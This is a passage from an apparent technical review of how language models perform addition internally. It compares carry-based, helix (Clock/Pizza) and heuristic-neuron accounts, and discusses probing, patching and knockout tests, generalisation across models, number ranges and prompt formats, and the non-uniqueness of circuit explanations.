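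The 50 per cent figure is best treated as the peak of a curve for interior digits. The paper's appendix reports that the first and last positions do not follow this curve, and suggests that the last position has stricter constraints because its possible values are discrete. The formula breaks down at the units digit. Nothing can carry into that digit, so the potential is 0, yet the formula still predicts a 50 per cent chance of a carry of −1. Someone testing the account should therefore report exact whole numbers separately.

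Sums near the boundary can also distinguish this account from the lookahead rule. The table gives the predicted chance that the first digit is wrong, again with σ = 0.05.

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Potential | Lookahead | Noisy carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140+250=390 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 147+255=402 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149+249=398 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 150+250=400 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

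### Steering and correcting the carry

Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry directly. They took digits whose column adds up to a number ending in 3 before the carry, so a carry of 1 gives 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They averaged the final-layer activity for correct 4s and for correct 5s, then shifted the activity in individual cases along the line between the two averages.

| Case | Potential | Push needed to change the digit |
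|---|---|---|
| Correct 4 | 1.62 | 0.5 towards 5 |
| Correct 5 | 2.36 | 0.5 towards 4 |
| Wrong 5, should be 4 | 1.96 | 0.1 towards 4 |
| Wrong 4, should be 5 | 2.00 | 0.3 towards 5 |

Changing an error took a smaller push than changing a correct answer, as the account predicts. But almost any account would predict this in the final layer, where the activity is about to become logits. Moving the activity from the average for 4 towards the average for 5 should raise the logit of 5 regardless of how the model carries, and a mistake made by a narrow margin should be easier to reverse than a confident answer. Probes can first read the carry potential well at around layer 24 of 36. A much better test of whether the model uses the carry potential would be to change it there and check whether the output digit changes to match.

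The correction test checks whether the model's digits are consistent with its probes. One probe reads the last digit of a column's sum before any carry, and another estimates the carry potential. If the model's digit doesn't fit any carry within a tolerance of the estimate, the method replaces it. Suppose the correct answer is 651 and the tens column adds to 14 before any carry. If the model writes 4 in the tens place, that digit implies a carry of 0. With an estimated potential of 1.12 and a tolerance of 0.1, only a carry of 1 is plausible, so the method changes the 4 to 5. With an estimate of 1.05, a carry of 0 is also plausible, so the 4 stays.

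With a tolerance of 0.1, the share of correct digits rose from 86.26 to 89.56 per cent, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent. The method fixed about 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the right ones unchanged. So the final layer often contains enough information to correct a mistake.

That supports the account only in part, because a simpler method did nearly as well. A probe trained to read the correct digit, without any theory of carrying, reached 89.13 per cent when its output replaced Qwen's. On Qwen3-8B, the simpler probe did better (95.5 against 94.6 per cent). Giving the method one true value at a time, with zero tolerance, was more informative. It reached 96.0 per cent with the true carry but only 90.5 with the true column sum. The carry is therefore harder to recover from the activity than the column sum, which fits the idea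 that the carry is also where Qwen goes wrong.

Retraining can test a proposed cause more directly. In Shintani's experiments, a small network had learned two-digit sums, in which the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1. On three-digit sums, it seemed to treat that digit as a signal that a carry had arrived. Extra training on examples aimed at this fault reversed the tendency, while the same amount of training on familiar examples did not. Accuracy on three-digit sums rose only from below 1 per cent to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent, because the network then produced the wrong lower digits. Even when an explanation of one fault is correct, fixing that fault may improve accuracy little while other faults remain.

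### Why an error detector is not an explanation

Probes can detect a model's mistakes without explaining how it adds. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers, on Gemma 2 2B's activations at the "=" token of three-digit sums. The probes predicted whether the first digit of the answer would be right, and most were over 90 per cent accurate on a set balanced between right and wrong answers. Other probes could identify the correct first digit with similar accuracy, even though Gemma got half of those sums wrong.

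Predicting a model's errors accurately doesn't reveal their cause, because many different faults can produce the same signal. When a model is about to make a mistake, its two best candidates are often nearly tied. A probe that detects this near-tie would work equally well whether the model had lost a carry, misread an operand or failed to convert a correct sum into logits. The probe might also pick up signs that the sum is hard, such as a next column that adds up to 9.

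Sun and colleagues checked whether their probes might be doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could already read the operands' digits with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but they couldn't read the answer well until much later in the model. This suggests that the later layers supply new information. Sun and colleagues think this is probably partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines, rather than a clean copy of the right answer that the model fails to output.

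The balanced set also makes the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. If a model gets the first digit wrong in 6 per cent of sums, a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would catch 54 of the 60 errors in 1,000 sums. It would also flag 94 correct answers, so nearly two thirds of its warnings would be false.

The detectors have practical uses. Those trained on bare sums were about 85 per cent accurate on the steps of written solutions to word problems. When Sun and colleagues prompted Gemma to redo the steps a detector had flagged, Gemma corrected up to 11.8 per cent of the 178 real errors. This is weak evidence about what caused the errors, since a second attempt could fix an error of any kind.

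A detector can still help test an account. For the noisy carry, a researcher could compare sums with the same carry potential and check whether the probe can still identify the ones the model gets wrong. If it can, the model's activity contains information about its errors that the carry potential leaves out, and the researcher could examine the flagged sums to investigate the apparent noise.

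## Testing other models, number ranges and ways of asking

An explanation can pass all the earlier tests and still describe only how one model adds two small numbers when prompted with just "a+b=". Testing a much broader claim, such as "language models add with circles", requires varying the model, the number range and the prompt in separate experiments, because an explanation can hold for larger numbers but not for other models, or the reverse.

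| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number range | Model, prompt | Find the circuit on sums below 200, then score it on 436+259 |
| Tokens | Model, numbers | Write 1234 as 1,234, which splits it differently |
| Model | Numbers, prompt | Repeat the analysis in another model family and at another size |
| Way of asking | Model, numbers | Ask for 36+59 in code or in a word problem |
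| Number of addends | Model, form of prompt | Ask for 36+59+21 |

A low score under the new conditions doesn't always count against the account, since the new task may be harder for any circuit of that size. To allow for this, researchers can find a second circuit of equal size under the new conditions and compare the two there:

$$G = \frac{F_{\text{new}}(C_{\text{old}})}{F_{\text{new}}(C_{\text{new}})}$$

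F is the faithfulness from the keep-only test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a circuit found on bare sums scores 0.60 on word problems and a circuit found on word problems scores 0.90. Then G is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, and the first circuit is missing something needed for word problems. If the second circuit also scored 0.60, G would be 1, and the first circuit's low score would not be evidence against it.

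### Sharing a representation, an algorithm or neurons

Two models share a representation if they store 36 in the same form, for example as points on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They share an algorithm if they reach the answer through the same intermediate results. Sharing neurons makes sense only within one model, where a researcher can check whether two kinds of prompt use the same ones. Neuron 8887 in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has no counterpart in GPT-J.

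Evidence that two models share a representation, an algorithm or a set of components is only weak evidence that they share the other two. Clock and Pizza networks represent numbers on the same circles but combine them differently, and the small networks trained only on arithmetic use the same steps to carry but different attention heads. Two different algorithms can also use the same neuron, because a neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 is useful however the model worked out the 5.

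The months questions show that a representation can mislead about how a model adds. Llama stores the names of the months on a circle, but it doesn't seem to find the month six months after August by moving six steps around that circle. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle at the last token, where the model combines the two inputs. They could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had already begun to emerge by layer 18. By then the model had computed an ordinary sum, as their patches from months to numbers also indicate.

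They also found that Llama does badly when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24. It can often name the right month even when it can't do the matching calculation with numbers, so success with one way of asking doesn't reliably predict success with another.

### Larger numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose operands from 0 to 99 so that every answer would be a single token in all three of their models. The largest single-token number is 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 999 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their 10,000 addition problems are 2 per cent of the roughly 500,000 that Llama could answer with one token.

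The GPT-J results may not hold for numbers of 100 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the direction along which its activity varies most. Activity along this direction rises almost in a straight line below 100, the range in which they fitted the helix, and then jumps sharply at 100. They take this jump to mean that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

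A direct test would fit the helix on 0 to 99, use the formula to generate the activity for 136, and patch that in place of the activity for 121 in 121+59. If the helix extends past 100, GPT-J should answer 195. The circles might extend past 100 even if the line doesn't, so the two are worth testing separately. The sums in the existing experiments go up to 198, but they appear at the last token, whereas the jump is in the numbers' own tokens after the first layer. Comparing how well the sum's helix fits below and above 100 would show whether it has a jump too.

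Larger numbers allow a more precise test of the 28 neurons in Llama. The neurons' periods all divide 100, so the numbers in 436 + 259 = 695 sit at the same points on the circles as 36, 59 and 95. If the neurons work the same way above 100, removing them should damage the last two digits of 695 but leave the 6 mostly intact. (This sum avoids a carry into the hundreds, which could also disturb the 6.) If the model instead lost the hundreds digit or still added normally after the removal, the explanation would have to change for larger numbers.

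### Numbers that take several tokens

Gemma 2 9B reads and writes each digit as a separate token. At the "=" in "36+59=" it has to output only the 9, then run again to output the 5. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, so it is little help with the first step. To get the 9 from the circle of period 100, the model would have to distinguish sums from 90 to 99, which lie between 324 and 356.4 degrees, from all others. An error of a few degrees could turn 89 into 90, so if the model works this way, its mistakes in the first digit should cluster at sums near multiples of ten.

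The model also may not need the whole sum at the "=" token. It could compute the tens digit there, including the carry, and the units digit on the next pass, when the 9 it has just written is part of its input. An alignment search for the full sum at "=" might then fail even though the model adds well. Researchers should also search for the separate digits and the carry at each position where the model writes a digit.

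Baeumel and colleagues found separate pathways for the digits in Gemma as well as in the Llama and OLMo models, so some evidence from both kinds of tokenizer supports the account based on digit groups.

Long numbers cause a different problem for models with multi-digit tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with one or two digits left over at the end. Take 723456+567890=1291346. If the model writes its answer in the same groups, it has to do the following:

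1. Add the first groups, 723+567=1290.
2. Add the carry from 456+890=1346, which makes 1291.
3. Output only 129, because the first token has room for three digits.
4. Start the next token with the 1 that was left over, which gives 134, and finish with 6.

The sum of the first two tokens never appears as a token in the answer. A model with a module that adds 723 and 567 perfectly would still need other parts to handle the carry and regroup the digits. Tests on single-token numbers can't reveal those parts.

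Errors in commercial models suggest that how a model groups digits matters. Bie and colleagues asked for 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. When the models misaligned the operands, the most common shift was three places in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, and one place in Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which read them one at a time. For example, a shift of one place turns 555555+123456 into 5555550+123456, so the answer starts with 5679 instead of 6790.

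These models differ in much more than their tokenizers, and those with single-digit tokens misaligned the operands more often overall. A cleaner experiment would change how digits are grouped within one model. Singh and Strouse (2024), cited by Bie and colleagues, made GPT-4 more accurate by inserting separators so that its tokens grouped the digits from the right. Researchers could use separators to test a circuit too, by finding it on 1234+5678 and then checking whether it still suffices for 1,234+5,678.

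### More than two numbers

With three numbers, an explanation has to specify the order in which the model adds them. In "36+59+21=", the model could compute 95 at the second plus sign, which comes after both 36 and 59, and add 21 later, or it could wait until the "=" token and combine all three at once. To distinguish these by patching, a researcher can copy the activity at the second plus sign from "21+17+21=" into "36+59+21=". If the model has stored the first sum there and uses it, the answer should move from 116 towards 59 (38+21). If the answer stays at 116, the model probably takes the operands directly from their own tokens.

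Whether a test uses two numbers or three matters for the lookup account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three last digits form 220 unordered combinations, compared with 55 for two. A model that adds in stages can reuse its 55 entries, whereas a model that adds all three at once would need a much larger table or a different method. Three numbers can also produce a carry of 2, while two produce at most 1. The lookahead rule and the noisy carry both predict that accuracy falls as the sum includes more numbers, so a decline alone doesn't favour either explanation.

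### Other models

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for a+b in all three of their models and took this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock algorithm. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the Pizza algorithm would also produce such a helix, and the results were weaker in Llama.

The models could also compute the sum differently, because only Llama's MLP neurons have built-in multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose GPT-J for their detailed analysis because its simpler MLPs make the neurons easier to interpret. The most detailed evidence for the Clock therefore comes from a model that gets about a fifth of the sums wrong and lacks the built-in multiplication best suited to the Clock.

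The Fourier structure that *Convergent Evolution* reports across language models doesn't show that they share an algorithm either. Feucht and colleagues cite it among several papers that found periods suited to base 10. The models probably have these periods because they all learn from text in which people write numbers in base 10. Such text could produce circles even in a model that adds badly or hardly at all. GPT-J has clear circles but fails on most sums of numbers up to 300. To show that two models share an algorithm, researchers would have to find the same computing step in both. For example, they could compare 47+48, 36+59 and 45+50 in each model to tell the Clock from the Pizza algorithm.

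Results can also vary with model size within one family. Naganna and colleagues trained probes to read the answer from the last token of three Llama models. The probes first passed 50 per cent accuracy at layer 19 in Llama 3 8B, layer 18 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 14 in Llama 3.2 1B. Layer 14 is almost the end of the 1B model, which leaves little room for the long readout stage that follows the sum in GPT-J. Edits to the digit groups in additions worked about half as often in Llama 3 70B as in the 8B model. Both results are reasons not to assume that an explanation of addition in one size of model holds for another, although neither shows that the models use different algorithms.

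Researchers should check that a new model can add before looking for its adding mechanism. The team that trained the 46 small arithmetic networks also surveyed 180 public language models and reported that only 7 per cent could add reliably. But *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were nearly perfect at addition. The two findings may be compatible, because the share of models that count as reliable depends on the length of the numbers, the wording of the prompt and the error rate allowed.

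Subtraction shows how much such choices can change a score. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, OLMo-2-32B gets over 99 per cent of additions right but only about 56 per cent of subtractions. Baeumel and colleagues report 99.5 per cent on subtraction for the smaller OLMo 2 7B, using three-digit problems that keep the digits independent. Negative answers might explain part of the gap, since a model that always left out the minus sign would get about half of subtractions right if the operands came in random order.

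### Symbols, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether heuristic neurons depend on how the question is asked. They wrote the same calculations as bare sums, as Python code and as word problems, each ending in a single-token answer. In three Llama models, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer for each format and kept the top 200 per layer. They then selected the neurons that ranked in the top 200 for all three formats.

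In Llama 3 8B, the three formats share 784 of the neurons that matter for addition. If these come from the full lists of 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, they are about a quarter of the neurons that matter in any one format. The overlap, as a share of all the neurons on the three lists, was highest for lists of 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined for longer lists. The most important neurons are therefore the most likely to be shared, while those further down the lists are more specific to a format.

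In the keep-only test, the shared neurons came close to the full model's score on addition and subtraction once the circuit had roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. In the knockout test, removing them quickly reduced the score, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and early layers running, so they cover only the last part of the computation. They also used the same three formats the researchers had selected the neurons from. Choosing neurons from two formats and testing them on the third, or testing them on a new format such as "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", would be a better test of generality.

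Naganna and colleagues tested arithmetic problems that the model gets right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

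They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that these neurons can produce the right answer in either format. Many of them promote answers directly, so copying their activity from a run that produced 95 may just copy the answer. The failed run could have used a separate, faulty mechanism to add the numbers and passed its result to the same output neurons.

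One check is to copy activity from a different calculation. If activity from a successful 21+17 in code makes the model answer 38 to a failed 36+59, the copied activity contains the answer. Naganna and colleagues included mismatched pairs in their design, so the rate at which those pairs produce the other calculation's answer would test this. A second check is to copy only the attention heads' output from before the sum forms. If the model then adds correctly by itself, the original failure was in bringing the operands together, and the adding step works in both formats.

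### Whether shared neurons do the same job

A neuron can matter in all three formats and follow a different rule in each. Naganna and colleagues therefore sorted the shared neurons into families, such as "result in a range" or "operand in a range", separately for each format. A neuron can belong to several. To compare two sets of labels A and B, they used the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

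If a neuron has the labels "result range" and "result remainder" on bare sums but only "result range" in code, the similarity is 1/2, and the neuron doesn't count as an exact match.

| Addition | Shared neurons | With a label | Exact match in all formats | Average similarity between two formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 661 | 492 | 44.3% | 0.79 |
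| Llama 3.2 1B | 332 | 203 | 36.0% | 0.70 |

In the 8B model, 53.9 per cent of neurons match exactly, far above the 5 per cent expected by chance. But about a quarter of the model's shared neurons have no label. If the 53.9 per cent refers only to labelled neurons, about 320 neurons have the same labels in every format, which is 41 per cent of the shared neurons.

The measure is strict because one extra label prevents a match, but it is also lenient because the families don't specify which range or remainder a neuron responds to. A neuron that fired for results from 150 to 180 on bare sums and from 400 to 430 in word problems would still count as a match. Comparing the neuron's activity on the same operands in each format would avoid both problems.

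The labels for results are more stable across formats than some of those for operands. In the 8B model, the family for results in a range has 387 neurons on bare sums, 389 in code and 411 in word problems, while the family for an operand in a range has 167, 96 and 175. This may be because the format mainly changes how the operands are presented and has less effect on how the model turns a result into an answer. In the 1B model, though, the family for results in a range varies from 71 to 151 neurons, so the pattern may not hold in smaller models.

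### How the operands reach the last token

Work on attention heads points to larger differences between formats. According to Naganna and colleagues, *All for One* by Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) identified a sparse set of attention connections that bring the operands to the last token for direct arithmetic. These connections worked across simple text prompts but failed on word problems and code, which seem to need additional parts of the model to interpret the question.

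This is compatible with the shared neurons. In a word problem about 36 apples and 59 more, the model has to find the two numbers and recognise that the question calls for addition. Different heads could do this for different formats and still pass on the operands in a form that the same later neurons can use. Since Naganna and colleagues left all the heads running, their tests could succeed even if every format had its own route. An explanation that covers both the route and the adding step should report separately how well each generalises, because a combined score could hide a route that works only for bare sums.

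More extreme changes to the prompt can make models get most sums wrong. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) tested 12 models that got 73.8 to 99.8 per cent of sums right with ordinary digits. When arbitrary symbols replaced the digits, accuracy fell to 7.5 per cent or less. The paper concludes that the models match patterns instead of following the rules of addition.

The failure could also lie in translating the symbols into numbers. Llama can turn August into 8 and add to it, but its training text lists the months in order many times, which isn't true of new symbols. To separate these explanations, a researcher could patch the helices for 36 and 59 onto the symbols that stand for those numbers. If the model then output 95, its adding step would be intact.

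The same paper checks whether a+b and b+a get the same answer, and finds that they don't in up to 20 per cent of cases. This check is an easy way to test any account of addition. If a model has already formed the right sum of 36 and 59, the later steps shouldn't depend on which number came first. If all errors arose after that point, it would be hard to explain why 36+59 succeeds and 59+36 fails. Neurons that respond to only one operand could explain the difference, as could attention heads that deliver the first number less accurately than the second.

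### Frontier and reasoning models

The accounts of what happens inside a model cover open models with up to 70 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no frontier model from 2026. Bie and colleagues tested larger commercial models, all from 2025 or earlier, but examined only their answers.

Accuracy figures from 2025 are already out of date. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal comparison updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, including five attempts at 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. This is a major improvement on the May 2025 results, but it doesn't show whether the newer models add in a new way or reached the answers in one pass.

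If a model can run code or write out its reasoning, a test should first establish where the calculation takes place. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script to add the numbers, and some of its remaining errors came from copying the script's result incorrectly. An account of addition in the network would not explain those answers. A reasoning model may also write out intermediate sums before it answers. An account of a single forward pass could still apply to each small sum, such as 6+9 in a written column addition, but the order of the steps and the handling of the carry would then be partly in the text. A fair test would identify the tokens at which the model produces a new sum and apply the account there, not at the final answer, which the model may only be copying.

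## Deciding between explanations that pass the same tests

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic without a robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they use one. Both accounts have passed keep-only and knockout tests, in some cases on the same models. Before choosing between them, it helps to check how much they disagree.

### One neuron, two descriptions

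Take a neuron that fires when the sum ends in 4. In one account it is a heuristic neuron, and in the other it reads a position on the circle of period 10. (Nikankin and colleagues file last-digit rules under digit "patterns". Their "modulo" rules cover remainders after division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. The difference is only one of labels.)

Both descriptions can be exactly right. Suppose the neuron's input is the sum of three waves in n = a+b that all peak when n ends in 4:

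$$x(n) = \cos\frac{2\pi(n-4)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(n-4)}{5} + \cos\frac{2\pi(n-4)}{2}$$

Then x is 3 for sums that end in 4 and at most 0.5 for all others. If the neuron fires only when x is above 1, it takes its input from circles and also follows a rule, which is to fire only for sums that end in 4.

The overlap test that Nikankin and colleagues use to label neurons can't distinguish a rule from a wave, because its result depends only on which sums get the largest contributions, not on how the contributions vary. Suppose a neuron's contribution is a smooth wave of period 10 that peaks for sums ending in 4 and is 81 per cent as strong for sums ending in 3 or 5. The sums with the largest contributions are exactly those ending in 4, so the neuron gets a perfect score for "ends in 4". The high share of labelled neurons is therefore no evidence against circles.

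Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that show this overlap. Each fires periodically as the sum increases, like a remainder heuristic, and writes to the circle with the same period.

Range heuristics fit the circles less well. Suppose a neuron fires when

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(n-165)}{100} + \frac{n}{200} > 1.4$$

The first term is a wave of period 100 and the second is the straight line of the helix. This neuron fires for sums from 152 to 181 and again starting at 243, which a true range neuron would not do. It looks like a range heuristic for sums up to 198, the largest that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, because only the first firing range falls within those sums.

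Two neurons in the last layer of Llama 3 8B illustrate the difference. The ten numbers that neuron 2919 promotes most all end in 63 or 64, as we would expect from circles whose periods divide 100. The ten that neuron 9208 promotes most are 250 to 259. Circles with those periods can't distinguish these numbers from 150 to 159, so explaining this neuron requires a longer period or an actual range rule.

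### Where the two accounts predict different things

The modulo rules include remainders after division by 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and the helix has no circles with these periods. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 but could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for the sum. This favours the circles, at least for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, but a few neurons with unusual rules might leave little trace in the residual stream. Some neurons probably match a rule by chance, though, because the list includes 83 different remainders for each operand and for the result. Knocking out only the neurons labelled with these unusual rules would show whether the model needs them.

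Held-out numbers provide another test. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with period 100 to GPT-J's activity on numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13 and so on up to 93 fell. These numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. A list of separate rules gives no reason to expect this. But the result concerns how the model stores an operand, so it doesn't rule out heuristic neurons, which could also read their operands from circles.

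A more relevant version would hold out sums instead, for example by fitting a neuron's behaviour on sums that don't end in 4 and predicting the rest. For the three-wave neuron above, the inputs on the other nine last digits are enough to recover the waves and predict the input of 3 on sums ending in 4. The neuron's activity is zero on all nine of those digits, so a fit to the activity would not predict its activity on sums ending in 4. The test should therefore cover both the input and the activity. If the waves predict only the input, the neuron reads circles and applies a rule to them. If they predict neither, it has probably memorised a special case.

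Removing neurons should also distinguish between the explanations. Suppose each circle adds cos(2π(n−c)/T) to the logit of a candidate answer c, with equal strength for all four periods. The table shows how much higher the logit of 95 is than the logits of some other candidates after removing one whole period.

| Period removed | Lead over 94 and 96 | Lead over 90 and 100 | Lead over 85 and 105 |
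|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88 | 4.05 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.05 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 2.19 | 4.05 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 2.05 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 0 |

When Feucht and colleagues removed the two parity neurons, probability moved to neighbouring answers. This matches the row for period 2, but it fits the heuristic account equally well, because removing the rule "result is odd" also helps the even answers. The row for period 100 is more useful for choosing between explanations. If only these circles carried the sum, 95 would tie with every other answer ending in 5. If range neurons or the straight line also carry the sum's size, the model should still answer 95 or a nearby number.

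The accounts differ most sharply over neurons whose rule doesn't fit the sum. On the circle of period 5, 95 is at 0 degrees. Take a neuron whose output arrow points at remainder 2, which is at 144 degrees. If the neuron follows the wave, its activity is −0.81 for 36+59. The negative sign reverses the arrow, which then contributes 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.65 in the direction of 95, compared with 1 for a neuron that points there directly. According to the heuristic account, removing this neuron should do little, because the rule "remainder 2" doesn't apply to 95. The circle account predicts that removing it should have about two thirds of the effect of removing the neuron that points directly at 95.

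Nikankin and colleagues compared knocking out matching neurons with knocking out random heuristic neurons of other types, but the random group mixes these helpful "wrong" neurons with irrelevant ones. A better experiment would remove three groups in turn: the matching neurons of one period, the other neurons of that period, and an equal number of equally active heuristic neurons from unrelated families. Only the circle account predicts that removing the second group will do more damage than removing the third.

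### How much each side concedes

Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features a partial view because many other features are also involved, along with heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. Their best evidence for other features comes from neurons that the circles formed by Fourier features can't explain. One neuron in the first MLP of Llama 3 8B fires for numbers near 17 or near 170. The numbers 17 and 170 have different positions on all four circles of the helix, but they look alike as text.

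Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models use a coherent algorithm for addition, but allow that it could be "one method of an ensemble". They note that some of the Llama neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' paper behave unlike any they found in GPT-J. Even in GPT-J, the neurons' effects on the logits are periodic but too complicated to describe well with simple waves.

For neurons that respond to last digits and other base-10 remainders, the two accounts most likely describe the same mechanism. The heuristic account covers more of the remaining neurons, although it also has more freedom to fit them. The main remaining disagreement is whether neurons with the same period work together, so that even those with the "wrong" label help produce the answer.

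### Many explanations of one small network

More generally, the usual tests might never single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

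Researchers found 85 circuits in one network that each reproduced its answers perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations, each assigning a logical operation to every neuron. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 placements.

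The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

These numbers don't apply directly to addition. XOR has only four possible inputs and two answers, so it constrains an explanation very little, whereas sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 provide 10,000 cases and 199 answers. Many of the "incompatible" explanations also differ only in where they place the same algorithm, which matters less to someone who wants to know how a model adds. But Llama is much larger than these networks, and nothing in the results suggests that size reduces the problem. For addition as well as XOR, perfect interchange accuracy for one algorithm is no evidence against another until someone has tested the other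 too. Researchers therefore need to run the same search for rival accounts of addition, such as separate digits with a carry, at the same layer.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see two mechanisms where there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the same copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, then the start of that sequence again, and has to continue it. Some circuits came from prompts with rare words and others from prompts with common ones.

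In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different kinds of word differed only slightly more than circuits extracted from different samples of the same kind. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.366 for different kinds and 0.385 for the same kind. Only 15 per cent of all the selected connections appeared for every kind of word.

When added to the shared core, the connections that seemed specific to one kind of word improved accuracy on the other kinds by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the kind they came from. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms in those networks.

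The experiment excluded digits and involved no arithmetic, so it provides no direct evidence about how models add, but its method is easy to apply to addition. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit on sums with a carry, such as 36+59, and a different one on sums without, such as 36+53. The researcher should repeat each extraction on new samples of the same kind, and run each circuit on the other kind of sum, before concluding that the model has a separate mechanism for carrying.

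Unequal transfer also needs careful interpretation. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones, probably because the circuits for rarer words were larger. A circuit found on sums with carries might also do well on easy sums because it is larger.

Two circuits may differ even if they share a type of structure. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) examined small models that learned modular arithmetic in two artificial languages. Removing selected Fourier components lowered accuracy by about 99 percentage points in each language. According to the paper, this does not establish that the frequencies or the complete circuits are the same for both languages.

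### Replacement features that change with the wording

Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a different kind of limit in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, which examines how far a replacement network can depart from the original model when the wording changes slightly.

They first compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In the layer with the least overlap, the score ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the replacement. A score of 0.27 means the two lists share only eight or nine features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the lowest score was 0.05, or about two shared features.

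They then used formal verification to bound the error for every point in a region around a sentence, including points that match no actual wording. A replacement for an MLP passes at tolerance δ if

$$\left\| \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{replacement}(h) \right\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for all } h \text{ in the region}$$

The left-hand side is the largest error in any single coordinate. In GPT-2 the errors grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this growth wasn't just a weakness of the proof method. Training a replacement to account for this bound cut the verified error by about 90 per cent, but the proof could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features. This may be partly due to the model itself, since its predicted next token changed for 21 per cent of the one-word substitutions.

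This result matters for the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which comes from replacement features. It doesn't affect the helix, the heuristic neurons or the 28 neurons in Llama, which all come from the model's own activity, and it isn't a result about uniqueness. Since 36 has no synonym with similar tokens, the natural check is to reword the request around it, for example as "What is 36 plus 59?", and see whether the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" remains among the most active. The proofs cover one layer at a time, so there is no guarantee yet for the whole route from operands to answer.

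### Restricting the allowed mappings

One response to the uniqueness problem is to set stricter requirements for the link between an explanation and the network. Requiring the link to be linear already rules out the arbitrarily complex links in Sutter and colleagues' proof. Méloux and colleagues suggest going further. Interchange accuracy tests only the activity that an explanation covers. The full theory of causal abstraction, on which interchange accuracy is based, requires the explanation to account for all of the network's states, unless there is a causal reason to leave a part out.

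The full requirement, that an explanation predict every answer after every edit, is too strict to be useful by itself. No current account of a large language model meets it. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, an explanation either is a causal abstraction of a network or it isn't, so the definition can't rank partial explanations.

A researcher could already run a graded version by reversing Feucht and colleagues' patch after layer 18, copying everything from 21+17 into 36+59 except the 16 directions they found for the sum. If those directions contain all that the model uses about the sum, the model should still answer 95. The share of answers that change would measure how much the account omits, whether that is a second copy of the sum or later layers that add the operands again.

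### Preferring the shorter explanation

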